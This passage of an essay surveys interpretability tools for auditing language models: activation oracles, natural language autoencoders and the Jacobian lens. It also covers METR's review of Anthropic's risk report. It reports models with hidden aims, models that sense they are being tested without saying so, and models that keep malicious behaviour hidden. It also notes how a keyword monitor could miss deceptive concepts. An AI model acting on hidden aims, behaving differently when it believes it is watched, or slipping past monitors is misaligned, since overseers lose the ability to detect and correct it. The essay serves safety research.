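Anthropic's team therefore judges its success by whether it catches misbehaviour that a model doesn't write about and finds the causes of real incidents. These results are harder to score than a proxy task because nobody planted the cause of a real incident, so there is no known answer to check against. The team still does some basic science, including on how training shapes a model's later behaviour.

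### Asking a second model

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed and tested the idea, which works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model they want to study on some text and record its activations.
2. They insert these activations into the oracle along with a question in plain English.
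3. During training they know the right answer, and they adjust the oracle's weights to make that answer more likely.
4. After training, they can ask about activations they don't understand.

Some of the training questions are conversational and others need only a yes or no. The oracle also trains on predicting the words that came before or after the activations. Nobody needs to label examples for this, because the original text supplies the answers.

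In one test, the researchers trained a model to play *Taboo*, in which it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without using the word. The oracle identified the aim of the game and the secret word from the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on situations far from the training data. Even oracles with narrow training often performed well, and adding more kinds of training data consistently improved their performance.

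An oracle could also get "tree" right by reconstructing the conversation from the activations and guessing the word from the *Taboo* player's hints, as the user is supposed to. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem *text inversion* and warns that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. For comparison, it would be useful to give an ordinary model the transcript and ask it the same question. If it did as well as the oracle, the activations would have added nothing. The paper proposes several improvements, such as giving the oracle activations from more than one layer and training it on text that the studied model wrote itself. But it expects the largest gains to come from a better unlabelled exercise, if someone can find one.

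Anthropic has a related tool that doesn't need questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of English in place of the dictionary entries.

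The researchers used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the descriptions suggested that the model believed it was in a test, although it had not written this down. The researchers had to confirm their findings with independent methods, because the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle settle on a false phrase that the second had learned to decode correctly. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the describing model may hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to help people monitor.

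### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced another of Anthropic's tools, the *Jacobian lens*. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. It uses arithmetic, rather than a second model, to produce the list.

An older method, the *logit lens*, takes the activations from a middle layer and scores the vocabulary as if they came from the last one. This works only if both layers represent things in the same way, and early layers usually don't. The Jacobian lens first translates the activations:

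1. For one layer and one text, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to each activation would change the numbers in the last layer, at the same token and at later ones.
2. They average the results over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a single table of numbers, *J*, for that layer.
3. To read a new list of activations, *h*, they multiply it by the table and score every token with the model's own final weights, *W*.

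The formula is

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

where *norm* rescales the list and *softmax* turns the scores into shares. The tokens with the highest shares are the readout.

Suppose each layer has only two activations, and in the last layer the first is the score for "fine" and the second is the score for "bug". A middle layer has the activations (3, 1). The logit lens treats these as the scores, giving 3 for "fine" and 1 for "bug". Suppose also that, on average, adding 1 to the middle layer's first activation adds 2 to the final score for "bug", and adding 1 to its second adds 1 to the final score for "fine". The Jacobian lens then gives 3 × 2 = 6 for "bug" and 1 × 1 = 1 for "fine", ignoring the rescaling. The averaging matters because an activation can raise a word's score in one text for reasons specific to that text.

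When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these concepts from the activations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour.

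That kind of intervention is the best check on a readout. The researchers can also measure how strongly two words are present in an activation and swap the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose the lens reads "Texas" while a model is working out the capital of the state containing Dallas. Swapping "Texas" with "California" should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't using the word, even though it was present. Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed everything the lens can read, and the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning.

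The lens cannot read most of the model's features. It detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, although extensions can handle some phrases, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. A readout with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that the model has no suspicious aim. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the lens shows what a model represents but reveals little about how the model computes it.

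Tests by other people have given mixed results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 model and on 22 of 23 layers in the next size up. More data did not help. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this doesn't refute the results on Sonnet, but it casts doubt on the general explanation that the J-lens works by correcting for differences between layers.

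Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens add noise by contributing very erratic values to the average, which may be part of the problem. They sorted the activations into groups, calculated a separate table for each group, and combined the tables in a way that mostly discards the bad ones. The improved lens picked up intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

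The lens could be practical for monitoring. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis*, running it while a model writes takes almost no extra computation if the lens checks for only a small set of words. But a monitor that checked only for "deceive" and "lie" could miss a model whose readout was "trick".

### Finding problems and ruling them out

The work on Sonnet 4.5 supports the view that understanding can be useful without being complete. So does a finding by Shone and Dunlap, who used neurons to study models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This matters to anyone relying on those methods, and the researchers found it without having to explain the rest of the model.

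These are cases of finding a problem, and it is much harder to show that there isn't one. Suppose that auditors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim. Their tool detects 60 per cent of hidden aims and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim falls only to

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4 per cent. With a tool that detects 99 per cent, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Auditors can estimate a tool's detection rate by testing it on aims that researchers have planted. But aims that arise by accident may be easier or harder to detect.

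Anthropic faced this problem when it assessed the danger from its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It based this conclusion on several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

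Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

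The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, the case for its safety gets weaker with each more capable successor. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its assessment. As capabilities grow, safety arguments will have to rely more on evidence about models' goals, which partial tools are worst at providing. Incomplete understanding is already enough to find and fix some faults, but nobody has shown that it is enough to establish that a highly capable model is safe. Both readings of the laboratories' change of strategy are partly right, but the second becomes harder to defend as models improve.

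### The case for carrying on

Some researchers think the change gives up too much. One commenter on Smith's post argued that looking for work that will be useful within about ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. A third, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, welcomed the change and thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

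*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers keep a method only when it beats simpler ones at a task, they will keep whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. DeepMind answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, if a single direction controls refusals, removing it should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and researchers can check whether it does. The team doesn't want complete reverse engineering to stop, but thinks its supporters should also have to show results on tasks.

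In 2025, more researchers were still working towards complete explanation than on pragmatic interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full time on pragmatic interpretability. Its page on *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 for that approach, including Chris Olah and Leo Gao. The two groups overlap, since Lee Sharkey appears on both lists, and the estimates predate Anthropic's announcement. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, complete explanation may take less work than the two laboratories assumed.

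### Models that explain models

Complete explanation could also become feasible if AI systems did most of the analysis. Amodei was already counting on models to label features and on automated methods to find circuits, and the DeepMind team lists investigations by agents among the field's successes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents given the activation descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data.

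More capable models may not be harder to understand, because they can also provide more capable instruments for studying models. An activation oracle and both halves of a natural language autoencoder are themselves language models. These instruments could therefore improve along with the models, even if the models' abilities moved further beyond people's.

The amount of work needn't be an obstacle. If there are a billion concepts, as Amodei guessed, and an agent needs ten seconds to label each one, a single agent would take over 300 years, but 10,000 agents would finish in less than twelve days.

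Checking the labels is harder. A person who spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen labels would need about four working weeks, and could estimate the share of correct labels to within about three percentage points. That would be a reasonable test of average quality. But if 1,000 of the billion concepts were involved in deceiving people, the chance that the sample included any of them would be about 1 in 1,000. The person could instead search for labels that mention deception, but that would work only if the agents had labelled those concepts correctly.

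The agents may also share the faults of the model they study. If that model hides something, an agent that is a copy of it could hide the same thing when describing it. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the assessment of Claude models, which may catch errors but is hardly independent. An older model whose behaviour people know better would be easier to trust, but it might not understand the newer model.

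To test whether the tools are improving as fast as the models, researchers could plant hidden aims in each new generation, give auditors the best tools of the time and a fixed number of hours, and record the share of aims they find. A falling share would support the forecast. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. So the method works on models of very different capability, but those results don't show whether auditors find a larger or smaller share of the problems in the stronger ones.
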